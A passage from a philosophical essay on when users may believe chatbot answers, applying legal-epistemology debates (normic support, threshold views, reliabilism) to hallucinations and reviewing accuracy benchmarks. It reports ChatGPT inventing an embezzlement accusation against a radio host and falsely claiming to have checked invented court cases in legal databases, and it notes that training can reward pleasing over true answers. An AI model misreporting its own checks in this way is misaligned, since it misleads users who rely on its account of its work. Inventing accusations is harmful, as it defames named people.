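The second reading is more plausible for question A. Developers can set the software to choose the most likely word every time, and it would be odd if this small change turned a worthless answer into a good one. Smith also describes a looser relation, approximate normic support, which requires only that a false claim would very probably have a special explanation. He thinks cold hits arguably meet this standard, because a laboratory error or an attempt to frame someone is far more likely than a chance match. "Canberra" should meet it too, because a wrong answer would much more probably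 come from a fault in the sources or the software than from a one-in-a-million draw.

An invented birthday, as in question B, does not meet even the looser standard. If the training data contain nothing about when the person was born, 3 July is no more normal an answer than 15 June, and a wrong date needs no special explanation. Smith's treatment of witnesses suggests that a source's mistakes are no longer surprising once we know it had too little information. That counts against the reply that the gap in the data does explain the error, much as Di Bello counts a chance match as an explanation.

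For question C, whether a term has ended since the model's training data ended matters more than how many months have passed. The outdated model named Anne Hidalgo as mayor of Paris on 1 March 2026. If she had already left office by then, there would probably have been an unusual cause, such as an illness or a scandal, because her term had only a few weeks left. For a user who knew this, the answer plausibly supported the claim that she was still mayor. A month later it no longer did, because it is normal for a new mayor to take over at the end of a term.

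This also separates Smith's account from explanationism, which holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if its truth is part of the best explanation of the evidence. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* (2019) argues that an explanationist theory deals with statistical evidence better than Smith's does. Explanationism works well for "Canberra", since the best explanation of the model's answer is that Canberra is the capital. But Hidalgo still being mayor in March cannot explain what people wrote in January. Smith rejects explanationism because of a similar case, in which a golfer watches a well-struck putt roll straight towards the hole and believes that it will go in. The belief seems justified, and a miss would need explaining, but the ball's later fall into the hole does not explain what the golfer sees now.

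### Does it depend on what the user knows?

To the user, an invented birthday looks exactly like one the model found on a reliable web page. We therefore have to decide whether to judge what is normal by the user's evidence or by how the model produced the answer.

Smith holds that whether a verdict is acceptable depends only on the evidence before the court, and that two courts with equivalent evidence should not reach different verdicts because of facts neither has heard. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who has never heard of hallucinations may be justified in believing an invented birthday. As far as this user knows, a source that gives an exact date has some basis for it, so a false date would need explaining. A user who knows that models make up birthdays for obscure people has different evidence, and would not be justified in believing the date even if the model had in fact found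 it somewhere reliable.

The better-informed user is entitled to believe less because the extra information has removed a reason for belief. We accept the same thing in court, where a juror who learns that the witness was drunk should trust her less than a juror who has not heard about it.

A general warning that chatbots make mistakes would not remove the support, because everybody knows that witnesses make mistakes too. A figure for the error rate would not remove it either. Smith argues that an eyewitness's report would not become merely statistical evidence if an expert attached a probability to it, based on extensive research into eyewitness reliability. He also thinks the logo on the Hertz truck supported Hertz's ownership whether or not anyone had worked out how often such trucks belong to Hertz.

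Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a user knows that the other 5% of its answers are wrong because something interferes, such as a misprinted source. A false answer would then need explaining, and the user may believe the answer despite knowing the error rate. Suppose instead that the user knows the wrong 5% are answers the model makes up when it has nothing to go on. If the user cannot tell which answers these are, a false one needs no further explanation, and the 95% is the same kind of evidence as a market share. The error rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the user may believe the answer.

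Smith's formal theory leaves some room for the opposite view. As Littlejohn and Dutant describe it, its ranking of situations depends on which world the believer is in. What is normal for a model might then depend on how models work, whether or not users know it. But in that case two users with the same evidence could be justified in believing different things, which is close to what Smith objects to in the sensitivity account.

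### Statistics that do call for an explanation

Even if Smith is right about buses and lotteries, some statistics seem to give normic support. In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann gives the example that climate change threatens 98% of insects but not the bark beetle. We want to know why the bark beetle is different. But if somebody picked an insect at random and got a bark beetle, the pick would need no explanation. So exceptions in Smith's examples may be unsurprising because of the random selection, not the statistics. Likewise, if a model named every European capital correctly except Lisbon, we would want to know why it got that one wrong.

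Blome-Tillmann uses this point to construct a case against Smith. In it, Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, attended a bullfight at which only 300 of the 1,000 spectators had paid. Leaflets in the arena said that opponents of bullfighting were responsible for the gatecrashing. Surveys show that 86% of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. If Luis paid, we would want to know why someone like him bought a ticket. If he gatecrashed as a protest, we would need no such explanation. The statistics therefore seem to support the claim that he gatecrashed, but it would still be wrong to hold him liable.

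In *Legal Standards of Proof*, Silva reports the possible reply that an explanation can be harder to find without being more necessary. Luis had some reason for going whether he paid or not. To get around this, Silva strengthens the case by supposing that Luis comes from a family that has protested at bullfights for 15 years. Security staff know all the relatives' faces and almost always turn them away, and the relatives then usually gatecrash. If Luis paid, there must be some explanation of how he got past the staff at the entrance. Silva still thinks it would be unjust to hold Luis liable because of what his relatives have done.

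Silva's solution is to require what he calls goal-directed normic support, which comes from knowing what a person or thing is disposed to do when it functions properly. For example, he has seen his mother lock her car thousands of times, so when he hears that she is at the grocery store, he concludes that the car is locked. This is statistical evidence, but it is also evidence of her character. She intends to lock the car, and people who function properly do what they intend unless something interferes. If she had left it unlocked, there would be an explanation, such as that she was in a hurry or pressed the wrong button. The evidence against Luis does not provide this support, because it shows what his family does and not what he is disposed to do.

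On Silva's view, eyewitnesses provide this kind of support indirectly, because human perception and memory have the function of representing the world accurately. A security camera does too, if we know it works as its makers intended.

### Training for truthfulness

Silva's examples of machines include toasters, washing machines and recording devices. If a language model's function were to answer truthfully, a false answer would be a malfunction, and we could ask what had caused it. Training may give models this function, but Silva takes a distinction from the literature on biological functions, between a thing's function and its other effects, that makes this less certain. A healthy heart pumps blood and makes a whooshing sound, but only the pumping is its function, so a heart that pumped silently would not be defective.

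For a base model, truth looks like a by-product of predicting text that is mostly true. When a base model continues a conspiracy theory with another false claim, it is doing what its developers trained it to do. The case that a false answer needs explaining is stronger for a finished assistant, because developers reward it for true answers. But they also reward it for answers that raters like, and a rater may like a false answer that sounds right. If the training mainly produces answers that please people, truth is still a by-product.

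Having the right purpose is not enough either. A toaster with a broken element is still meant to toast bread, but nobody should infer that there is toast in it. On Silva's account, the user has to know that the model has the disposition to give true answers. This seems reasonable for Canberra. For the current mayor, the model may have the disposition, but outdated training data could prevent it from exercising it, just as packaging can keep a fragile glass from breaking. A successful search would remove that obstacle.

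No training can make a model reliably give the right birthday when it has no information about the date. But if developers successfully trained it to output "I don't know" in such cases, and the user knew this, an invented birthday would be a malfunction that called for an explanation. Any date the model gave would then have normic support, even if it had learned no new birthdays.

The user would need the right kind of record to know that a model has such a disposition. Silva discusses Charles Shonubi, who made eight trips to smuggle heroin into the United States. Customs officers caught him on the last trip with 427.4 grams. Prosecutors used data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport to estimate how much he had carried on the other seven. A statistician concluded there was a 99% chance that he had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on those seven trips. An appeal court rejected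 the estimate because the evidence was not specific to Shonubi. Mark Colyvan and colleagues later suggested that evidence of his own past behaviour would have been specific enough. For a chatbot, this would mean a record of how the same model has answered questions of the same kind. Test results for other models, or for an earlier version under the same brand name, are more like the data on other smugglers.

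## Is a high probability of truth enough?

The judges in Shonubi's case rejected an estimate that the statistician said had a 99% chance of being correct. Much of what people believe about history, medicine or their neighbours is less certain than that. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it is probable enough, whatever kind of evidence supports it. If they are right, a user who knows that a model is nearly always accurate on some kind of question is justified in believing its answers to such questions.

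### The threshold view

On the threshold view, a person is justified in believing a claim if, and only if, the claim is probable enough on their evidence:

P(claim | evidence) ≥ *t*

The threshold *t* is high but less than 1, say 0.95. If a market share and an eyewitness make a claim equally probable, they justify belief in it equally well. The view gives sensible results for many of a chatbot's answers. A user who knows how accurate models are on capitals is justified in believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A user who knows that models make up obscure birthdays is not justified in believing one, since an invented date is very unlikely to be right. The user is also justified in believing that the little-known Brazilian footballer grew up speaking Portuguese, because nearly all Brazilians do. We get these results without deciding which possibilities are nearby or what is normal.

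The best-known objection concerns a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. If *t* is 0.95, you may believe of each ticket that it lost. If justified beliefs always combine, you may then believe that every ticket lost, which you know is false. Henry Kyburg, Richard Foley and other philosophers avoid this by denying that justified beliefs always combine. Their reply seems reasonable, because small risks add up, as in a report of 100 claims that are each 99% likely to be true.

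In *Against Legal Probabilism*, Smith objects even to the separate beliefs about the tickets. He imagines a "truth fairy" who offers to give you many true beliefs and correct many false ones if you will believe that 1997 was a leap year. Accepting would make your beliefs more accurate overall, but it would not justify the belief that 1997 was a leap year. Smith thinks that someone who believes of every ticket that it lost is making a similar deal, knowingly accepting one false belief to gain 99 true ones.

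The two deals differ because your evidence makes it practically certain that 1997 was not a leap year, but makes each belief about a ticket 99% likely to be true. A defender of the threshold view judges each claim separately, so they don't have to say that a belief is justified by the other true beliefs that come with it. Smith's example is instead a problem for people who think we should believe whatever makes our beliefs most accurate overall.

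### Reliable processes

On reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, justification depends on the process that produces a belief, while on the threshold view it depends on the believer's evidence. A user who has never thought about a model's accuracy may be justified in believing its answer "Canberra" on Goldman's theory, but on the threshold view the user needs evidence that the answer is probable. The two views can also disagree in the other direction. If a user has read a model's excellent test results and somebody then secretly replaces the model with one that is right half the time, the user still has evidence that the answers are probable, but the process is no longer reliable.

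Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) applied reliabilism to computers and called the result "computational reliabilism". They think people can be justified in trusting a computer's output even if nobody can follow how it was calculated. Vandenburgh explains that this view still requires more than a good test score, since systems often do worse in use than on the data their developers chose. The evidence of reliability might have to include a history of successful use, tests under varied conditions and the support of experts in the field. For example, pharmacists' experience with a chatbot could be better evidence that its answers about medicines are reliable than a high mark in a medical exam.

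Adler (2005) challenges the idea that reliability is just a high share of true beliefs. He describes a manufacturing system that is excellent but produces exactly one defective widget in every thousand. Someone who assumed, without looking, that each widget was sound would be right 99.9% of the time, but Adler compares the process to a lottery. A reliabilist can either accept that the assumption is justified or require the process to respond to the particular widget. The second option gives up the claim that being right often enough is all that matters.

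Vandenburgh accepts that a reliable model can justify its user's beliefs, but thinks users should not trust it unless they are in a position to know that its answers are true. One of his reasons is that people need knowledge before they may stop inquiring or act on a claim. This requirement seems too strict. A doctor may prescribe an antibiotic that works in 95% of similar infections without waiting three days for a laboratory to identify the bacteria. The doctor does not know that the antibiotic will work, but waiting could be worse for the patient.

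### Probability thresholds in court

Hedden and Colyvan (2019) argue in *Legal Probabilism: A Qualified Defence* that legal standards of proof are best understood in terms of probability. The main attraction of this view, legal probabilism, is accuracy. As Smith sets out the argument, if the probabilities courts assign are well calibrated, then 95% of the defendants they consider 95% likely to be guilty are guilty. In that case, a court that convicts only when guilt is at least 95% likely can be confident that no more than 5% of the people it convicts are innocent.

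The threshold can also reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and *p* is the probability of guilt, a conviction does less expected harm than an acquittal when

10 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 10/11 ≈ 0.91

Joe, who carried a television out of the looted store, is 99% likely to be guilty, so on this calculation the court should convict him. In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Krauss defends such verdicts against what he calls the consensus among philosophers and legal scholars. He points out that people are also harmed when courts acquit the guilty. Pritchard cares whether a mistake could easily have happened, but Krauss doubts that anyone at risk of a wrongful conviction would care about that rather than how likely the mistake was.

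Smith replies with a strong argument for acquitting Joe. Suppose Joe is convicted, and the store then finds a recording that identifies the other 99 people who carried out televisions. The evidence against each of them is the same as the evidence against Joe, so it would be arbitrary to convict some and not others. But if the court convicts all 100, it knows that it is convicting an innocent person, though not which one. Smith compares this to framing an innocent person to calm a city after a series of crimes. He concludes that the court must acquit everyone, including Joe.

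A legal probabilist can answer that every court system eventually convicts innocent people. Smith thinks that running this risk is morally different from deliberately convicting an innocent person, which seems right. But that difference concerns how a state may treat people, and no innocent person is imprisoned when a chatbot user believes 100 answers about medieval battles while knowing that one of them is wrong.

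A second objection to legal probabilism is that it misdescribes what courts do. According to Pardo (2026), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, American judges generally do not tell civil juries to look for a probability above 0.5. Juries compare the two sides' explanations and choose the better one. A plaintiff might then win with an account that is only 40% likely, if the defendant's is 25% likely and the remaining 35% belongs to possibilities neither side raised. Pardo also treats knowledge as an aim of legal proof, not a requirement for every verdict.

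### When statistics justify belief

Silva takes a position between the threshold view and its critics. He thinks merely statistical evidence justifies belief in some cases, such as his lottery machine that discards odd-numbered tickets, but not in an ordinary lottery. He also changes the story of the missing phone so that the owner knows Jake has regularly stolen phones over the last several years and Barbara has no criminal record. Silva thinks the owner may now believe that Jake took the phone. If readers hesitate because the accusation is serious, he suggests they imagine that all this happened a century ago and everyone involved is dead.

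His principle applies when the evidence supports a claim only by making it highly probable. It allows a person to believe that something has a certain property if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the person may rationally believe that the thing is disposed to have the property in certain circumstances, as part of working properly;
- this, with the rest of the evidence, justifies a high enough credence that the disposition has taken effect.

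The lottery machine is disposed to reject odd numbers because it is supposed to, so someone with an odd-numbered ticket meets both conditions. An ordinary lottery is supposed to pick a number at random, so it works just as well if it picks yours.

It is harder to see how Jake could be functioning properly when he steals phones. Silva answers that people who function properly do what they choose to do, and Jake regularly chooses to steal. He compares Jake to an espresso machine designed to switch off when it has no water. If someone drills a hole in the tank, the machine will keep switching off, and it will still be working as designed. The comparison makes sense, but it stretches the idea of a purpose a long way.

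Silva also considers a machine that discards odd-numbered tickets but came into existence by a quantum accident. The machine has no purpose, so his principle permits high credence that an odd-numbered ticket has lost, but not belief. A defender of the threshold view could fairly ask why the machine's origin should matter if it works the same way.

Records can also justify belief in another way. Silva imagines a broken washing machine that has worked for two years whenever its owner switched it on and kicked it twice. Nobody designed it to work this way, but the owner may believe that it will work tomorrow, because such a record is strong evidence of a cause. Users can reason in the same way about a model that has named every capital correctly, whatever its developers meant it to do. The record would be less useful for the footballer's mother tongue. It might show that the model reliably gives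 the most common language of a player's country, and this player could be an exception even if the model worked as usual.

### Is it a fetish to want more than accuracy?

Enoch and colleagues think it would be fetishistic to choose a less accurate court system on philosophical grounds. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they extend this charge to every epistemic quality a verdict might have, including knowledge, justification and certainty. Their test for whether we value something for its own sake is whether we would give up anything else for it. A teacher who valued entertaining classes for their own sake, and not only because they help students learn, would sometimes accept that students learn a little less. Enoch and colleagues would not accept a single extra false conviction for the sake of knowledge. They add that anyone who would has to explain why courts should stop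 at knowledge and not insist on knowing that they know.

They allow that knowledge could break a tie between equally accurate systems. They also suggest that individual jurors might aim at knowledge even if the people who design the courts should not. An umpire should think only about where the ball went, even though the designers of baseball's rules should think about what spectators enjoy. Similarly, a developer should perhaps choose the more accurate of two versions of a model, while a user reading a single answer could still ask whether it gives them knowledge.

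Ross (2022), in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*, replies that accuracy can be a fetish too. Mistaken verdicts matter mostly because of the harm they do, and if a court's verdicts had no consequences, nobody would much mind if they were wrong. Ross also notes that if courts add a requirement for conviction, they should convict fewer innocent people, though more guilty people will go free.

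A medical example shows the trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 patients each ask whether a new medicine is safe to take with one they already use. One source answers from what is true of most medicines of the same type. It is right for 990 patients, but it would have given the same answer if a patient's combination were an exception, so a belief based on it is insensitive. A second source looks up the particular combination but misreads 5% of the records, whatever the correct answer is. Beliefs based on this source are sensitive, but it is right for only 950 patients.

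The insensitive source makes 10 mistakes and the sensitive one makes 50. If every mistake does the same harm and patients can ask only one source, they should choose the insensitive one. Choosing the sensitive source would mean accepting 40 more mistakes, with no clear benefit from its sensitivity.

Patients can often ask more than one source, however, and then a sensitive source is worth consulting despite its higher error rate. Suppose the two sources make their mistakes independently, and patients see a pharmacist, who is always right, whenever the sources disagree. The sources will disagree about 59 times. In about 50 of these cases the sensitive source has misread a record, and in the other 9 or 10 the insensitive source is wrong. Both will be wrong about only one patient in 2,000, so undetected mistakes fall from 10 to fewer than one, though this takes 59 visits to a pharmacist. A second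 source that also relied on what is true of most medicines would have repeated all 10 mistakes.

A patient can also learn from a source's insensitivity that the 99% doesn't apply to her. The first source is wrong only about exceptions, so if she has a rare kidney disease, she has reason to expect more than a 1% risk of a wrong answer. Enoch and colleagues could accept this, because the reason for wanting sensitivity here is that it helps avoid mistakes. Their charge still holds against anyone who would want sensitivity even if it prevented no mistakes.

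### Acting on credences

Perhaps users don't need to believe a model's answers. They could give each answer a probability of being true and choose the action with the best expected result. AI forecasters are a good test of this idea, because they give probabilities and people judge them by the accuracy of those probabilities. The forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, runs contests in which AI systems compete with people.

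Suppose such a system gives a 20% chance that a river will flood a shop next week. A flood would do £10,000 of damage, and a barrier costs £1,000 to hire. The expected damage without the barrier is 0.2 × £10,000 = £2,000, so the owner should hire it. The owner does not know that there will be a flood, and would be wrong even to believe it. The forecast is still useful, and it would not be a hallucination if the river stayed low.

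Forecasting contests also show how to reward a source for responding to the particular case without asking whether anyone's belief is sensitive. A common measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score,

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is well calibrated and has an average score of 0.21. Another says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and is also well calibrated. That forecaster's average score is 0.09, which is much better because lower scores mean less error. Someone who wants only accurate credences therefore already has a reason to prefer a source that can tell rainy days from dry ones.

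Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, goes further and calls the concept of knowledge a relic. He thinks concern with knowledge distorts how courts use statistics and hinders other activities. Forecasting fits his view well, since asking whether a forecast amounts to knowledge would not help the shop owner. People still need beliefs to keep their reasoning manageable. Someone booking a flight to Australia's capital cannot keep track of the tiny chance that it isn't Canberra, along with the chances that the airline has gone bankrupt and that the calendar is wrong. When a claim is nearly certain and little depends on it, acting on a belief leads to the same result as acting on a credence. For a drug dose, where even a small chance of error matters, the user does better to keep the probability in mind.

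### Accusing a named person

Credences work less well for blame. Ross draws on Buchak's observation that we blame people for something only if we believe they did it. Someone who is 60% confident that a friend broke a promise does not give the friend 60% of the blame. A government may quarantine a person who has a 50% chance of carrying a deadly disease, but it does this to manage risk, and nobody expects the person to apologise. A court that returns a guilty verdict tells the defendant that they have done wrong. Ross thinks the verdict is legitimate only if the people the court speaks for could reasonably believe that too. Littlejohn's *Justified Belief and Just Conviction* also compares a guilty verdict to a moral accusation, and concludes that requiring justified belief is not a fetish. According to Ross, Papineau would rather change our practice of blame so that we could blame people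 on statistical grounds.

Another explanation is moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes of a belief can affect how much evidence it needs. A user who accepts a model's answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia wrongs no one, even if the answer is false. But a user who accepts a false answer that a named accountant stole from a client wrongs the accountant, perhaps even if the user never repeats it. On this view, 97% accuracy on both kinds of question might be enough to justify the belief about the capital but not the one about the accountant.

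Raising the threshold *t* when a false belief would wrong someone is one way to express this, but it doesn't explain the reluctance to condemn Joe. If *t* is 0.999, we can imagine that 10,000 people carry televisions out of the store and only one of them has paid, so the probability that Joe is a thief is 0.9999. We can construct a similar case for any threshold below 1. Someone who thinks it would still be wrong to believe that Joe is a thief has to require a different kind of evidence.

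Silva thinks his account undermines a common argument for moral encroachment that starts from cases like these. If statistics about a group fail to justify belief even about a lottery ticket, which can't be wronged, then the failure may have nothing to do with morality. One could also say that moral harms are reasons not to act on a belief or repeat it, but don't affect whether the evidence supports it. This seems enough to explain why a newspaper should check an accusation more carefully than a date.

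A Georgia court considered a false accusation of this kind in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found out that the accusation was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial. It held, among other things, that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, since ChatGPT had shown him warnings that it could be inaccurate and he knew that it sometimes made things up.

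Riehl was justified in doubting the accusation even without moral encroachment. An invented crime, like an invented birthday, has no connection with the facts, and very few people embezzle money, so the accusation was too improbable to believe even on the threshold view. Moral encroachment would matter more with a model that was nearly always right about such things, because users would be more likely to believe its rare false accusations.

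## How can users tell when to believe an answer?

Frederick Riehl had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters, and a user can have equally good reason to believe a chatbot about the capital of Australia. But many people have never considered how these cases differ and would accept both answers. If the model is reliable about capitals, that may be enough to justify their belief that Canberra is the capital, or they may also need a reason to think the model is reliable.

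### Does the user need a reason?

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, imagines hearing that the main road through town is closed. You might hear it from a friend who is often right about such things, or from a new neighbour you have never met and whose reliability you have no evidence about. Suppose the neighbour is in fact almost never wrong about roads. A reliabilist can say that your belief is justified. An internalist will reply that you would just as readily have believed a neighbour who makes things up.

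Externalists, who deny that you need such a reason, often appeal to perception. In *Chatbot Epistemology*, Schneider gives the example of an espresso cup in your hand. On the externalist view, you are justified in believing the cup is there because your eyesight is reliable, even if you have no idea how it works.

The comparison with eyesight is imperfect because people don't have to choose between reliable and unreliable eyes, whereas chatbot users see reliable and unreliable answers in the same window and have to decide which to accept. The philosopher Edward Craig argued that a good informant must show some sign that lets people recognise them as one. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, draw on this idea to argue that a system can produce accurate answers and still leave users without adequate grounds for relying on them.

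A standard for believing answers can also be too strict. On the internalist view, as Schneider describes it, users would have to understand the model's actual reasoning, or at least have the word of an expert who has access to it. By that standard, a juror could not believe an eyewitness without an expert's account of the witness's memory. A source can be accurate even if nobody understands how it works, though Schneider treats the opacity of models as a failure of reliability.

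It is more reasonable to require that users have some evidence that the model is accurate on questions like theirs. They can look for it in published tests, for example.

### How often are current models right?

The company Artificial Analysis made one of the largest tests of what models can answer from memory. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. Models have no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

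In October 2026 the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of its answers correct. But Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It scores 54, and Fable 5.1 scores 46.

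From these figures we can work out how often each model is right when it gives a definite answer. Fable 5.1 must get 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong, so about 68/90, or 76%, of its definite answers are right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis reports that 11% of the questions it fails to get right receive a wrong answer, while the rest receive a partly correct answer or none. If *c* is the percentage it gets right,

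*c* − 0.11 × (100 − *c*) = 54, which means *c* ≈ 58.6

Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 4.6% of the questions wrong, and about 93% of its definite answers are right. Fable 5.1 answers more of the questions correctly, but a user has more reason to believe an answer from Gemini 4 Carbon.

Models have become much better at abstaining. Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it fails to get right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the figure for Gemini 3 Pro was 88% in late 2025, on the original version of the test.

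The wording of a question can also affect whether a model abstains. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models, mostly small open ones, about terms and people that do not exist. The models made up an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what something meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Users who meet an unfamiliar term might therefore do better to ask first whether it is real. The rates varied even more between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, although the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

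Search tools help a great deal. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model correctly answered 91.5% of BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. Search also makes the choice of model less important. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* summarises tests from late 2025 in which three leading models scored between 31% and 76% from memory, but between 73% and 84% on a separate set of questions with search. Longer research tasks are still difficult. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which gave every model the same search tools, the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had an answer precision of only 68%.

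Most people ask easier questions than these. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and had another model with web access check the replies. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, only 0.8% of its claims were false, but 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a reply usually makes several claims. For example, if a reply makes seven claims and each has a 0.8% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is

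1 − 0.992⁷ ≈ 5.5%

### Accuracy on different kinds of question

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that it makes sense to give a chatbot a single accuracy figure, because accuracy depends on the topic, the wording and the model, and developers can change the model between conversations. The tests support his claim that accuracy depends on the topic.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five small or fairly old commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about well-known facts and half were about news stories from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended. Each question had four answers and the option "not enough information". Without search, the models got 98.5% to 99.5% of the well-known facts right but only 19% to 39% of the news questions, with abstentions counting as wrong. GPT-5 mini scored 99% and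 37%, so its average of 68% is a poor guide to its accuracy on either kind of question.

With search, GPT-5 mini's score on the news questions rose to 83%. But GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did worse on questions without a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1, rewarding right answers found by searching and penalising failures to search. Both models scored about 0.84 on questions with a time cue and just under 0.6 on the others. Adding "as of today" to a question about who holds an office is probably a worthwhile precaution.

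Chatbots that can search still make many mistakes about the news. For Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, experts judged 12,542 answers from four popular chatbots to 3,136 prompts. They found a material flaw in 90% of answers about the American midterm elections. That count included answers with a clear partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. Factual errors were less common. According to *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, they appeared in 26% of answers to questions not tied to current events and 44% of answers about breaking news. The rate was 27% for the economy and 45% for Iran and war powers.

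The choice of chatbot can affect the reliability of an answer more than the question does. In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote and found that 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or out of date and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. But the error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

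Some test scores measure more than truth. In the HealthBench tests, a model grades answers to medical questions against criteria that physicians wrote, and an answer can lose marks for leaving something out as well as for being wrong. On the Professional version, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, and the other five models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 52.1% and 60.9%. Because omissions can lower the score, 63.4% does not mean that over a third of what GPT-6 Astra tells doctors is false.

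Omissions can still mislead people. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers to many of the questions were accurate, but that several models described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A user in Scotland could receive an answer that is correct for England and be unable to tell from the reply that it doesn't apply to them.

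Test results give users some of the evidence they need, but mostly about broad kinds of question. Someone asking about a particular battle or a particular benefit will rarely find a test that covers it.

### The usual checks on a source

We judge most sources without test results. Magnus considers five ways of doing this and argues that all five work poorly on chatbots. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which had no search tool, so his arguments need testing against current systems.

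One way to judge an answer is by its source's authority. Magnus thinks chatbots cannot have any, because they model what people write but not the world people write about. He describes two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, although it had no access to any.

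A current assistant can open a legal database and link to the case, so the user can rely on the court's website instead of the chatbot. This is an improvement, but it depends on what the assistant finds and whether its answer follows the source. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity published corrections.

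Users can also judge an answer by its style, but this is less reliable for models than for people. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they learned the style and the subject together. Models learn the style from physicists' texts and can write that way whether or not a particular claim is right. This is still true of better models, which write even more like experts.

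Magnus accepts that users can reject some answers by checking whether they are plausible. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, the answer was that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Users can tell from the name alone that this is wrong. But Magnus thinks plausibility is no reason to accept an answer, because guesses and facts look the same in a chatbot's answers.

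This part of his argument is weaker now. Gemini 4 Carbon gives neither a fully correct nor an incorrect answer to more than a third of hard questions, so it guesses much less often than ChatGPT 3.5 did. When it does give a date, the date deserves more confidence. But a date's plausibility is still little reason to believe it, since most invented dates are plausible too.

A fourth method is to test a source on things you already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, but spot-checking is a clearer name, since calibration usually means a match between confidence and accuracy. The method works for human experts because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where yours does, but it can mislead with ChatGPT. When Magnus asked directly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he started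 with a related, much-discussed argument, it answered well, then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible.

Spot-checks can also mislead because the facts a user already knows tend to be widely known, and models get those right most often. Someone who tested GPT-5 mini on well-known facts would find it about 99% accurate, and might then trust it on last week's news, where it was right 37% of the time without search. A better spot-check uses questions of the same kind as the one the user cares about. To test a chatbot on minor medieval battles, for example, the user could look up three other minor battles in a history book and ask about those.

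### When several models agree

The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. Whether he is right depends on how often the chatbots make the same mistakes.

Suppose that two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Then

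P(both right) = 0.9² + ρ × 0.9 × 0.1

P(both wrong) = 0.1² + ρ × 0.9 × 0.1

On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong also agree with each other, so we can calculate how often they are right when they agree:

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |

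If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the risk of error falls to about 1% when they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the risk is still 6%, and with a correlation of 1 it stays at 10%.

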